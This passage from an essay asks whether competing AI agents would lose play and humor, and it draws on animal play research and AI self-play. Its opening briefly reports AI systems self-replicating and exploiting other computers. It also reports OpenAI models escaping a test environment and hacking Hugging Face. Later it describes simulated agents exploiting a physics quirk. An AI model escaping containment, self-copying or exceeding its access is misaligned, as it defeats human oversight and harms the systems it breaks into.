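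Boudry thinks some systems will probably go feral, by accident or malice. He expects a long arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) consider the danger closer. Their *Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that current systems are domesticated, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A reader commenting on that essay pointed to a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By Boudry and Friederich's test, those models would be feral only if people had also lost control over which systems multiplied. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational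 risk thresholds*, complain that regulators still have no measurable way to decide when a system has crossed that line.

Going feral would not remove domestic traits at once. A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people shaped their ancestors. Feral AI systems might also keep joking for a while, depending on how much the jokes slowed them down and how fast the systems copied themselves.

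Another limit on what people's choices can preserve is that people can judge complex AI systems only from the outside, by what they do, as Müller and his colleagues point out. Boudry agrees, and notes that breeders managed with the same limit for millennia. Customers can therefore reward an agent for being funny but not, or not directly, for enjoying the joke. Their choices may keep humor as a performance while joking for its own sake disappears. Bostrom would count that as a loss, since he wants to preserve the enjoyment.

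### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom sees only two solutions if agents that never play would win by default. People could stop such agents from arising, or they could change what competition rewards so that eudaemonic agents do well.

Bostrom calls it a "non-starter" to try to prevent new kinds of agent from arising. Agents could catch random copying errors by checking every copy against the original, but new kinds can also arise when existing agents learn, improve themselves, pick up new ideas or combine their mental modules in new ways. To prevent all of that, a society would have to forbid experiment and stop changing, which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He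 thinks prevention could play a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

Bostrom prefers to change the rewards. Laws and customs already do this when they make one way of life more successful than another. A ban on efficient but joyless ways of working would be wasteful, so he suggests taxing them and subsidizing eudaemonic agents. The joyless workers could stay, and might make the others richer, as long as they did not take over the resources that eudaemonic agents live on.

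People who value playful agents could also pay for them privately, without taxes, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. The workers might steal from the others or get laws passed in their own favor. The descendants of playful agents might lose their taste for play. And the survival of playful agents is a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they paid for it. A million people might want playful minds to exist a thousand years from now, but each might spend their money on something else because their own contribution would make almost no difference. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with airlines fails here, because passengers pay for safety to protect themselves. A customer who wants an amusing assistant will likewise pay for one, but nobody buys an assistant to ensure that amusing minds exist in the distant future.

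Taxes and subsidies protect hobbyists only if no rival can escape them. Suppose again that workers leave 4 percent more copies each week than hobbyists do, and that a country with equal numbers of both taxes the workers by about 2 percent to support the hobbyists. Both groups then grow equally fast, so the hobbyists keep their share of the population. But a country that starts at the same size, contains only workers and taxes nobody grows about 2 percent faster each week. It is twice as large as the first country after 36 weeks and more than twenty thousand times as large after ten years. Bostrom argues that selection then acts between countries instead of between agents.

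Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution permanently. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. With no outside competitors, it could support play indefinitely. Bostrom acknowledges that trying to create a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide tyranny, and he leaves open what people should do now.

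A singleton may not be necessary for the traits to persist. Bostrom imagines a war in which agents can permanently and verifiably commit to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents join the winning side early and are safe afterward, though he considers this a wasteful and dangerous way to reach something much like a singleton. Less drastic measures would also be enough if play proved useful, or if giving it up brought only a tiny advantage.

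### Where the two cases disagree

The case for loss and the case for persistence give different answers to these factual questions:

1. What is play for in animals? If it is only practice, Branwen's catbot can do without it, but Hanson's argument also relies on trust and discovery.
2. Do animals and people stop playing when they are hungry or in danger? If they do, agents living near subsistence might stop too.
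3. Do simulation and self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, replace play, or are they play under another name?
4. Why did evolution make useful behavior pleasant, and could a designer get the behavior without the pleasure?
5. When does a reward for curiosity help a machine to learn, and when does it lead the machine astray?
6. Does a changing world full of competitors keep exploration worthwhile, or do agents eventually know enough to stop?
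7. If art and music show off an artist's abilities, could agents prove the same abilities more cheaply?
8. Are art and music instead by-products of other abilities, or a way of holding groups together?
9. What does humor do, and would a machine that has to notice its mistakes or get along with others need it?
10. Do AI agents already play, joke or explore when nobody rewards them for it?

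## What animal play is for

Whether copied skills could replace play depends on what play does for animals. Biologists have suggested more than thirty functions and agree on none of them, partly because the functions are hard to test. Animals that play a lot differ in many other ways from animals that play little, and researchers can hardly stop a young animal from playing without disrupting the rest of its life.

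### Which animals play

*Play in Elephants* describes play in animals from invertebrates to fish, birds and mammals, and calls the search for a single function "fruitless". In 2022 researchers at Queen Mary University of London reported play in bumblebees. They let bees walk to a feeding area along a clear path with small wooden balls to the sides. Bees left the path to roll the balls, and some did so dozens of times, though it brought them no food. Young bees rolled more than old ones, much as young mammals play more than adults.

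Play evolved independently in several of these groups, so it may not serve the same purpose in rats as in bees. But playful animals share some traits. A passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias describes them as active, with fairly high metabolic rates, enough food and a way of life that calls for flexible behavior. Most species that play with objects are hunters, scavengers or omnivores. Species that play by running and leaping tend to live in trees, water or other complex surroundings and to rely on escaping from predators.

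Play therefore seems to match the skills each species needs. We would expect this match if play were practice, but also if it were a by-product, because a hunter has a pouncing reflex that leaves can trigger by mistake and a cow doesn't.

### What the theories predict

Groos's theory that play is practice is the easiest to test. If it is right, kittens that pounce on more leaves should become better hunters, and young animals that wrestle more should later win more real fights. The theory also explains why lion cubs stalk and antelope fawns gallop, a pattern that the zoologist Lynda Sharpe describes in *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007).

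A broader version, the motor-training hypothesis, is that play builds the body and nervous system that many skills require. Animals play most at about the age when their muscle fibers specialize and new connections form in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* gives this overlap as a reason to think play aids both processes. If so, kittens that play more should run, climb and land better, even if they don't hunt better.

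Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play is training for the unexpected. They argued that playing animals deliberately put themselves in awkward positions and learn to recover, physically and emotionally, when they lose control. If so, a kitten that plays more than its sister might catch no more mice but recover faster after slipping off a wall. The theory fits Sharpe's observation that new objects, new partners and unfamiliar surfaces such as mud or snow trigger play.

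Pellis and Pellis argue from studies of rats that play fighting develops the parts of the brain an animal uses to deal with others. Rats can play, using the full set of moves, without the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But they need it, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, to adjust their moves to what a partner does and who the partner is, according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*. If play trains this ability, a rat that never played should know how to fight and mate but misjudge when and with whom.

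If play is for social bonding, animals should fight less with their favorite playmates, help them more and stay with them longer. If play has no function, animals that play more should do no better at anything and grow slightly less, since play uses energy.

### Does play teach hunting and fighting?

Caro examined what makes a cat a good hunter in *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation* (1980) and in a thesis. In the thesis, Caro found that playing with objects as kittens had no effect on how well cats hunted. Cats hunted better if they had met live prey as kittens, and better still if their mother had been there. They also specialized in the kind of prey they had met when young, and experience with one kind helped them little with another.

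If catching one kind of animal teaches a cat so little about catching others, playing with a leaf probably teaches it little about catching mice. Some kittens that hunted badly also became competent adults, so cats can at least sometimes learn later what they missed as kittens. But Caro's negative result applies only to play with objects. Kittens also play with each other, and some parts of that play became more closely linked with hunting as the kittens grew.

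Meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups, are a good species for testing whether play teaches fighting, because a few dominant animals do most of the breeding and win their position in serious fights. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, tested this over six years with 76 wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert that were used to people. Those that won a dominant position had played no more as youngsters than the littermates they defeated, and had done no better in their play fights.

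Sharpe also tested whether play creates social bonds. She followed 45 pups from eight litters, each in a different group. One pup played twice as often as a shy one but attacked her littermates over food just as often. Pups that had just played together were as likely as any others to fight within the next ten minutes.

Play did not predict loyalty either. Meerkats go without food for the day to babysit newborn pups, and the playful ones babysat no more than the rest. One of the most dedicated babysitters, Bandit, had played relatively little. Meerkats usually stay with their group until about two years old, but the very playful Goblin left at eleven months. Meerkats that left did not choose their favorite playmates as companions.

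Sharpe concludes that play probably does not improve cooperation or fighting in any mammal. She argues that meerkats depend so heavily on both that, if play could improve either, they would surely use it that way. But meerkats may have other ways of getting along, and play may do more for animals with fewer of them. A study of Belding's ground squirrels, however, suggests that young squirrels that play-fought more developed better motor skills. Sharpe's results are strong evidence about meerkats but much weaker evidence about rats or apes.

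Otters juggle stones by lying on their backs and passing them rapidly between their paws, and sometimes through their mouths. Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) asked in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* whether juggling makes otters better at extracting food. They watched 50 otters at three sites in Britain, noting what each was doing every three minutes for up to 12 hours. Most were Asian small-clawed otters, which pull crabs and shellfish apart, and six were smooth-coated otters, which mainly eat fish.

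The researchers then gave the otters three puzzles with minced meat inside: a medicine bottle with a loose lid, a slit tennis ball and a pair of toy bricks that had to be pulled apart like a mussel. Otters that juggled more were no more likely to get the meat out and no faster at it, though they spent more time handling the puzzles. Smooth-coated otters sometimes broke a puzzle open and kept playing with it instead of eating the meat.

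Allison and colleagues warn against dismissing the practice theory on this evidence. Many of the older otters had arthritis, which could have hidden any benefit of juggling. An otter might also have nimble paws but not understand how a medicine bottle works. The researchers suggest repeating the test with mussels or clams.

Age also complicates the practice theory. Among otters up to 11 years old, the older ones juggled less, as the theory predicts. But otters over 11, which are too old to be practicing for adult life, juggled more than the younger group, with a median of 19.5 sightings compared with 5. The researchers suggest that these otters had more spare time because they were no longer breeding, or that juggling slows the decline of the brain. The old otters all lived at the same wildlife park, so conditions there may have contributed.

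All three tests compared animals that had some opportunity to play, so they can't show what happens to animals that never play. If a little play is enough, animals that play twice as much will be no better off, just as people who eat twice the vitamin C they need are no healthier. Meerkats that never played might fight badly, but nobody has observed such meerkats, and Sharpe sees no way of producing them without disrupting their lives in other ways.

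### Evidence that play helps

The best evidence for a benefit comes from wild Assamese macaques in Thailand. In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) recorded how much infants played and when they mastered new movements, measured the natural food supply, and tracked the infants' growth with photographs. Infants that spent more time in vigorous play before acquiring a skill acquired it at a younger age. The playful infants also grew more slowly, and might mature later and have fewer young as a result, according to *A childhood dilemma*, a press release on innovations-report.

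Brown bear cubs that played more were more likely to live until they left their mothers, Fagen and Fagen (2009) found in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, using records from 1985 to 1994. Robert and Johanna Fagen watched bears catching salmon at Pack Creek, on an island in Alaska. During the early summers they kept watch from a platform in a tree for 12 to 15 hours a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brown Bears Eternally Playful, Say Researchers*.

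A correlation between play and survival is weak evidence that play helps animals survive, because healthy, well-fed animals both play more and survive better. Suppose half the cubs in a group are well fed, play for an hour a day and have an 80 percent chance of surviving, while the rest are hungry, play for ten minutes and have a 40 percent chance. The playful cubs would survive twice as often as the others even if play did nothing for them. *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (2002), by Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues, found that wild meerkats played more when given extra food.

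To address this problem, the Fagens used regression, which in effect compares cubs in similar circumstances. They concluded that the link between play and survival did not come solely from the cubs' condition, litter size, salmon supply or differences between mothers. But regression can only adjust for factors that researchers measured. For example, a cub with a mild, undetected infection might look well fed but play less and die sooner.

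Cause and effect may also run the other way. *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)* points out that in earlier research on motor skills, animals that already moved well may have played more because they could. The macaque study reduces this problem by counting only the play that came before each new skill. Better health or nutrition alone probably doesn't explain the link either, because it should have made the playful infants grow faster, and they grew more slowly.

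Some doubt remains even about the macaques. Infants may already differ at birth in how much energy they put into growth and how much into nerves and muscles. Those with early coordination might then play more and grow less without learning anything from play. Only an experiment could rule this out. Sharpe made the same general point in a 2011 comment on the blog Mainly Mongoose. If she had found that playful meerkats fought better, she wrote, she could have said only that they *may* use play to learn to fight.

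Recent research on apes has the same limitation. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (2024) compares wild orangutans at two sites, Suaq and Tuanan. Young orangutans usually stop playing alone with objects when they are weaned, at around six or seven. At Suaq, where adults regularly use sticks to get at food, this kind of play remains common at older ages. The practice theory predicts this, but two sites differ in many ways besides tool use.

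In wild chimpanzees, social play goes along with reaching milestones such as traveling independently, grooming animals outside the family and trying to mate, according to *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes* (2026). Play may not be the cause, since strong and confident youngsters might simply do everything sooner.

### Rats that could not play

Laboratory rats are the main animals in which scientists have been able to test the effects of preventing play. Animals can spend more than a fifth of their time playing in adolescence, and scientists have long kept young rats alone to stop them from playing. Rats raised this way develop many problems, including poor social behavior, anxiety and difficulty learning.

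Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* why we can learn little about play from these results. An isolated rat loses all company, not just its playmates, and being alone is stressful. Many researchers also kept their rats alone until the day of the test, so recent isolation may have caused some of the effects. Most studies also used only one sex, usually males.

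Marquardt and her colleagues therefore divided a cage with a clear plastic wall that had 98 holes, each 1.5 centimeters wide. Two young rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other through the wall but could not wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and a control group lived in ordinary pairs. The separation lasted two weeks in one experiment and just over three in another. The researchers then returned all 196 rats to normal housing and tested them as adults.

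After the longer separation, males that had missed out on play, whether isolated or kept behind the wall, mounted females less often than the controls did. Females showed no such change in mating behavior. Neither sex became more anxious or worse at remembering objects or recognizing other rats.

The other effects are less certain. Isolated males were more aggressive toward an intruder than controls, but the increase in males from behind the wall fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Males from behind the wall also spent unusually long near an unfamiliar rat, but only after the shorter separation. Isolated males, which had not played either, did not do this. If a lack of play were the cause, both groups should have shown the effect, and the longer separation should have produced it too.

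In a smaller experiment, rats could push a lever to free a cagemate from a box that cold water dripped into. Rats that had lived with a wall between them and their cagemate were slower to do so during the first six days, but not during the next six. Perhaps play had taught the other rats to care about a companion's distress, or the separated rats may just have been less attached to each other.

The males still mated, only less, so "indispensable" is too strong a word for what they lost. The plastic wall also kept the rats from sleeping in a heap, and its 1.5-centimeter holes left little room for grooming each other. The experiment still comes closer than isolation does to testing play by itself, and it supports the idea that play, or close physical contact, prepares male rats for adult social life.

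*Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* (2024) reports weaker effects than earlier work would suggest. The researchers isolated young rats for the three weeks in which rats play most. Some of the rats lacked a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia, and the researchers expected that missing play would make their behavior more abnormal. The effects were modest, except that the rats without the gene almost stopped mounting, a behavior that also declined in Marquardt's males.

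These experiments do not show whether play changes the brain as Pellis and Pellis propose. According to *The role of sensory experience in the maturation of prefrontal cortical circuits* (2026), social experience probably shapes the prefrontal cortex during development, but social experience includes much besides play. Sharpe found no evidence in meerkats for the functions she tested. She thinks the most likely function of play is to promote growth of the cortex, partly because of research on rats.

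### What a good experiment would need

An experiment on play should randomly assign young animals to play more or less, while keeping their food, exercise and company the same. It should include both sexes and return all the animals to ordinary conditions well before testing them. It should also test several abilities, because the theories predict different benefits. If play is practice, it should improve the skills the animal rehearsed. If play is training for the unexpected, it should help the animal recover from unfamiliar kinds of falls or frights. If play is social training, it should help the animal deal with strangers.

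In *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, Heather Bell and her colleagues separated play from company by raising young rats with either siblings or adults. Adult rats don't play with the young, so a rat raised among adults has company but hardly any play. Changing young rats' social lives in such ways alters the shape of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, though that isn't in itself a benefit. Adults may also treat a young rat differently than siblings do in ways other than play.

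Adding play may be easier than removing it. Because novelty triggers play, researchers could give some wild litters new objects without changing their food, then follow all the litters until they breed. This would show whether extra play helps, but not what happens to an animal that never plays.

### What copying could replace

Caro's findings suggest that cats learn hunting mainly from prey and from their mothers, so their play with objects may have some other purpose. If so, copying hunting skill instead of practicing it, as Branwen's catbot does, would not serve that purpose.

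There is better evidence that play improves motor skills and the social abilities of male rats. Copies of an AI agent could in principle inherit both, along with the ability to cope with the unexpected. But if new kinds of mishap arose, some agent would have to train again. Play would then become rare, because one agent would do it on behalf of thousands.

Hanson's argument also relies on play building trust, which can't be gained by copying a skill. Sharpe's meerkat results suggest that even highly cooperative animals may build trust without playing. Her results don't extend to what people learn about each other from joking and games, but Hanson still can't infer that play builds trust just because social play is common.

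If play is a by-product with no function, copying a trained AI system has nothing to replace. If play does have a function, it could build abilities once or maintain them, and the difference matters especially for machines. Researchers could test this by letting animals play normally while young and then preventing them from playing as adults. If the animals kept their abilities, play would have built them permanently, and a copied AI system could start with them already in place. If the abilities declined and recovered when the animals played again, play would maintain them, which might explain why old otters still juggle. A stored neural network doesn't deteriorate with age, so even if play maintains abilities in animals, an AI system would need to play only if its surroundings changed.

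## Do hunger and danger suppress play?

Bostrom expects play to disappear when agents have barely enough to live on. Hanson replies that animals have always lived that way and still play. Biologists have tested part of this by watching animals through lean seasons and, in a few cases, by changing how much they ate. Most species play less when food is short, but in the best-studied cases the young don't stop altogether.

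### What play uses up

In a comment on Mainly Mongoose's *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), Sharpe recalls that biologists assumed until the 1980s that play took a lot of time and energy, and then rushed to measure it. They found that young mammals spend about 3 to 8 percent of their time playing. Play takes about 1 percent of the daily energy budget in white-tailed deer, 2 percent in pronghorns, 2 to 3 percent in rats and 4 to 9 percent in cats. The figure for cats agrees with Martin's. All these energy figures are well below 15 percent, the top of the range Hanson quotes.

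Most of an animal's food goes into staying alive, so play that uses a small share of its daily energy can still use a large share of what is left for growth. According to Sharpe, the pronghorn research showed that fawns would have been 7 percent larger at weaning if they had put the energy they spent on play into growth. Similarly, the Assamese macaques that played more grew more slowly.

Hanson writes that 22 of the 26 fur seal pups killed by sea lions had been playing. *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, by Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, reports a matching figure from Harcourt's 1991 paper. Sharpe adds that the pups spent only 6 percent of their time playing. Taken at face value, these figures mean that sea lions killed pups about 86 times as often per hour of play as per hour of anything else.

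That ratio is surely too high, because the pups played in a dangerous place. Jones, Wood and colleagues (2020) note that beaches and water give Antarctic fur seal pups a chance to play and swim but also expose them to more injury and death. Suppose that Harcourt's pups spent 10 percent of their time in the pools, that they did all their playing there, and that the four pups killed while not playing also died there. Then an hour of play was less than four times as deadly as an hour spent in the pools doing something else. The 10 percent is invented, but the example shows how much the ratio depends on the time pups spend in the pools without playing. The report that the playing pups seemed not to notice the others fleeing is better evidence that play itself added to the danger.

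### When food runs short

In the clearest experiment, Sharpe and colleagues gave wild meerkats extra food for weeks. The fed pups, subadults and adults played more than twice as much as meerkats that got nothing extra. The additional energy contributed to this increase, which wasn't explained solely by the time the fed animals saved by foraging less. Pups that gained more weight over six weeks also played more, but weight gained over a single day made no difference to how much they played afterward. Meerkats seem to adjust their play to their energy reserves, not to their last meal.

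The result partly supports both Hanson and Bostrom. Wild meerkats living on what they can dig up do play, but less than half as much as they would with more food.

In an experiment described in *Play Behavior* (1982), Müller-Schwarze and colleagues cut the milk of white-tailed deer fawns by a third. The fawns played 35 percent less and were 9 percent less active overall, but they grazed 62 percent more, which made up for almost all the missing energy. If play takes only 1 percent of a fawn's energy, playing a third less saved very little, and some of the drop may have happened because the fawns were busy eating. Langenau (1973), in *Aggression and Play in Penned White-Tailed Buck Fawns During Winter*, also found that the amount of play depended on food and space.

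Other species fit the same pattern. In 1976, Baldwin and Baldwin simulated poor conditions for squirrel monkeys in the laboratory, and the monkeys played less. Later fieldwork found the same in vervet monkeys and in hyraxes, which are small African mammals. These results come from *Play in the domestic cat is enhanced by rationing of the mother* (Bateson, Mendl and Feaver, 1990), which cites them because its own cats played more when their mother's food was rationed.

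Bateson and his colleagues had eight mother cats each raise two litters, one with unlimited food and one on about 80 percent of what the mother would normally eat. The rationing lasted until the kittens were twelve weeks old. At ten to twelve weeks, the rationed kittens played with objects in 11.9 percent of the moments sampled while they were active, compared with 7.4 percent for the unrationed kittens. The two groups did not differ much in how often kittens played with each other. One mother, Dixie, had severe diarrhea while nursing her unrationed litter and ate less then than she did on rations. Her unrationed kittens played more than her rationed ones, which is consistent with the mother's hunger being the cause.

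The researchers suggest that a mother who is short of food weans her kittens early, and that kittens facing early independence fit in their play while they can. The more rationing reduced a mother's availability in the first 18 days, the more it increased her kittens' play with objects some 50 days later (a correlation of 0.91). With only eight families, this is suggestive at best. The kittens were never really hungry, since they grew as fast as the others. Bateson and his colleagues think that serious starvation would probably suppress play in cats too.

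The mother cats protected their kittens by absorbing the shortage themselves, and something similar happens in apes. In *Ecological variation in adult social play reveals a hidden cost of motherhood*, Sabbi, Kurilla and colleagues (2024) analyzed ten years of records on wild chimpanzees in Uganda. The records covered about 4,000 bouts of play, according to Discover Wildlife's *Chimp moms play 'airplanes' with their kids*. When food was scarce, adults stopped playing with each other and focused on feeding themselves, but mothers kept tickling and chasing their young.

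When food is scarce, chimpanzees split into smaller groups, and a mother is often alone with her offspring. She may play more because nobody else is there to play with them, or because the young need play so badly that she will go hungry to provide it. Machanda and Sabbi, in *Playing with the kids is important work for chimpanzee mothers*, say that researchers still have to test which explanation is right.

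Orangutans are a harder test because they have among the lowest metabolic rates of any mammal and little energy to spare. *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost* (Jacobson, Ashbury and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 years of observations of 31 infants and their mothers at Tuanan in Borneo. On days when her infant played with another infant, a mother traveled about 40 percent farther than on days when she and her infant were alone, and she fed less. Part of the extra travel came from meeting other orangutans, since mothers who did so without any infant play also traveled about 20 percent farther. The day before a play meeting, mothers tended to move toward the other family's home area, which suggests that they were seeking it out. Infants were more likely to play with each other when there was more fruit, but they never stopped entirely, even when fruit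 was extremely scarce.

Earlier research cited in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* found that unweaned orangutans spend 15 to 45 percent of their time playing alone and at most about 1.5 percent playing with others. Solitary play did not vary detectably with the fruit supply, either at Tuanan or at Suaq in Sumatra. Social play fell in lean months only at Tuanan, the poorer site, where mothers also met other orangutans less often. So scarcity reduced social play partly by leaving infants with fewer playmates, and it had no detectable effect on most of the infants' play.

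### When a predator is near

Fear stops play faster than hunger does. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp put a small tuft of cat hair into a chamber where young laboratory rats had been wrestling every day. The rats had never met a cat, but they stopped playing, and they played less than usual for several days after the hair was removed. It makes sense for the fear to last after the smell is gone, because a rat loses little by missing a few days of wrestling but could be killed if it wrestles near a cat.

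Müller-Schwarze and Müller-Schwarze found that black-tailed deer fawns play only after meeting more pressing needs, including sleep, food and safety from enemies. But danger can suppress play only if the animal notices it, and the fur seal pups apparently did not.

### Surplus resource theory

Burghardt explains these patterns with his surplus resource theory. According to the theory, an animal plays when it has energy to spare, faces no urgent threat or need, is under-stimulated, and has a way of life that gives it a varied range of behavior. The surplus usually comes from parents. A kitten can chase leaves because its mother hunts for it, whereas most young reptiles have to feed and defend themselves from the day they hatch. Zookeepers can also supply the surplus, which may be why the turtle in Washington had time to play with a basketball.

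The theory explains why feeding meerkats makes them play and why hungry fawns play less, but not why kittens play more than usual when their mothers' food is slightly rationed. It also risks being circular, because Burghardt's fifth criterion for play requires that the animal be fed and free of serious stress. Under a strict reading, nothing a starving animal does counts as play. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers counted pounces, chases and wrestling regardless of how hungry the animal was.

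Surplus resource theory is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that animals play near subsistence. So is his own list of playful species' traits on Overcoming Bias, which includes having enough food.

### Switching play off and losing it

Nearly all the evidence above concerns animals that change how much they play within a lifetime, while Bostrom's scenario is about losing play over generations. A fawn that plays less during a milk shortage can start again when the milk comes back, but more food won't restore play in a lineage that has lost the capacity for it.

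Invented numbers can illustrate when selection would favor each. Suppose that playing raises an animal's number of surviving young by 3 percent in a good season and lowers it by 2 percent in a bad one. An animal with a switch plays only in good seasons, but having the switch lowers the number by 0.2 percent in every season, perhaps because it sometimes misfires. If half of all seasons are good, animals that always play average 0.5 percent more surviving young than animals that never play, and animals with the switch average 1.3 percent more. If only one season in twenty is good, animals that always play average 1.75 percent fewer than those that never play, and animals with the switch average 0.05 percent fewer, so never playing is slightly better than having the switch. If good seasons stopped coming, even a switch without this drawback would be useless, and selection would no longer weed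 out the mutations that broke it.

The animals Hanson cites live near subsistence on average, but some seasons are better than others. In a good season, meerkats cannot breed fast enough to use up the extra food right away, so they have a surplus for a while. In Bostrom's scenario there would be almost no surplus, because a population of software agents that doubled every week would absorb a 10 percent increase in its resources in about a day. So the fact that animals play despite frequent hunger is weak evidence about whether agents under constant scarcity would play.

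Better evidence would come from lineages that have reduced or lost play. There are many, according to the passage Hanson quotes, but it doesn't give scarcity as the reason. We know a little more about the house mouse. Sharpe says that ordinary house mice virtually never play, but that researchers have bred a highly playful strain from them. The mice must have kept some inherited variation in playfulness, so they hadn't permanently lost the capacity to play. Scarcity isn't an obvious explanation for why they play so little. House mice eat almost anything, often live on food that people have stored, and have a fast metabolism, which should make them playful according to the list Hanson quotes.

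Orangutans, by contrast, live on very little and still play. But their food shortages also end. At Tuanan, the monthly share of trees bearing fruit ranged from 0.1 to 14 percent. No animal discussed here has lived in the permanent shortage that Bostrom imagines, so the animal evidence can neither confirm nor rule out that such a shortage would eliminate play.

### Agents on a permanent budget

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing for each task and never increases it. The agent's situation would resemble a permanent food shortage, because any computing it used on a joke or a digression would leave less for its work.

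The resemblance is limited, because a shortage of computing doesn't by itself change a trained network. Without retraining, the agent would keep its tendency to play even after ten years of shortage, although it might not have enough computing to act on it. The tendency would disappear only if the company trained the agent further with a penalty for waste, or replaced it with one that used less computing. The company could also save the old version and restore it later, which no lineage of animals can do with an ancestor.

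An agent may also not adjust its play to conditions as meerkats and deer do. Their ancestors went through many good and bad seasons, and those that adjusted their play did better. An agent would learn to adjust only if its training included both generous and tight computing budgets. If it always trained on a tight one, it might never play, even when it later had computing to spare.

Finally, the animals that kept playing through shortages were mostly young ones whose mothers made sacrifices for it. A company that lets a system explore freely during training, at its own expense, is somewhat like the orangutan mother who walks farther and eats less so that her infant can meet another. The strict budget would begin only when the system was put to work, and by then it might already have learned what it could from exploring.

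## Do self-play and simulation replace play?

AI systems practice during training, much as young animals do, but engineers usually decide what they practice. If this practice gives a machine everything that play gives a kitten, engineers can copy the result into new machines without having them play.

### Playing against oneself

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that comes down to four steps:

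1. A neural network looks at the position. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates how the game will end, from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random settings, so its first estimates are worthless.
2. The program looks ahead by playing out 800 continuations, guided by the network's estimates. It usually plays one of the moves it explored most, though some random noise makes it try others. The same network plays both sides until the game ends.
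3. The program records the positions, how much it explored each move, and the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to fit the record. Suppose the network rated a position +0.2 for a player who went on to lose. The error is (-1 - 0.2)², or 1.44, and training changes the settings slightly to reduce it. If the program spent 60 percent of its search on a knight move that the network had given a probability of 20 percent, training also raises that probability.

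The adjusted network then plays the next games. It keeps improving because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first choice, so each game gives it good moves to imitate.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate them. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It also played 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, winning 90 and losing 8.

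Every copy of the chess network plays as well as the original without practicing, but the skill is narrow. Silver and colleagues had to train a separate network for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied self-play to hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded one team for hiding and the other for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Eventually the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics that the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers did not reward tool use. The agents learned it because each team had to respond to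 the other's new strategies.

### Practice in simulated worlds

Branwen's catbot would practice in simulation, because a robot cannot fall over 44 million times in a real room. The simulator uses domain randomization, which means it picks new physical details, such as how slippery the floor is, before each attempt. The catbot tries to pounce, the simulator scores the attempt, and training adjusts the network. The network never receives the physical details, so it has to infer them from how its first few steps go, and it gets better at this over many attempts.

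However, the engineers choose what varies. A robot that has practiced on floors of every slipperiness may still fail on a floor covered with marbles. Even small changes can cause failures. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that can find the refrigerator in the apartment where it trained may fail in one with a different layout. Generating apartments at random gives more variety, but some will be too easy for the agent to learn anything from. The proposed solution, so far a proof of concept, is to match the difficulty of each new environment to the agent's current ability.

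Engineers can also replace the simulator with a world model, a network that has learned to predict what a robot will observe after each action, and have the robot practice inside these predictions. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) describes a way to measure how useful such practice is by training the robot in the world model and then testing it in the simulator that the model imitates. The test matters because a robot could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as the seekers exploited the simulated physics, and that skill would be useless elsewhere.

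### Language models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own exercises. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. If the program runs safely and gives the same output twice, it becomes a problem. Depending on the kind of problem, the model then has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of what it does. The computer checks the answers, so no person has to.

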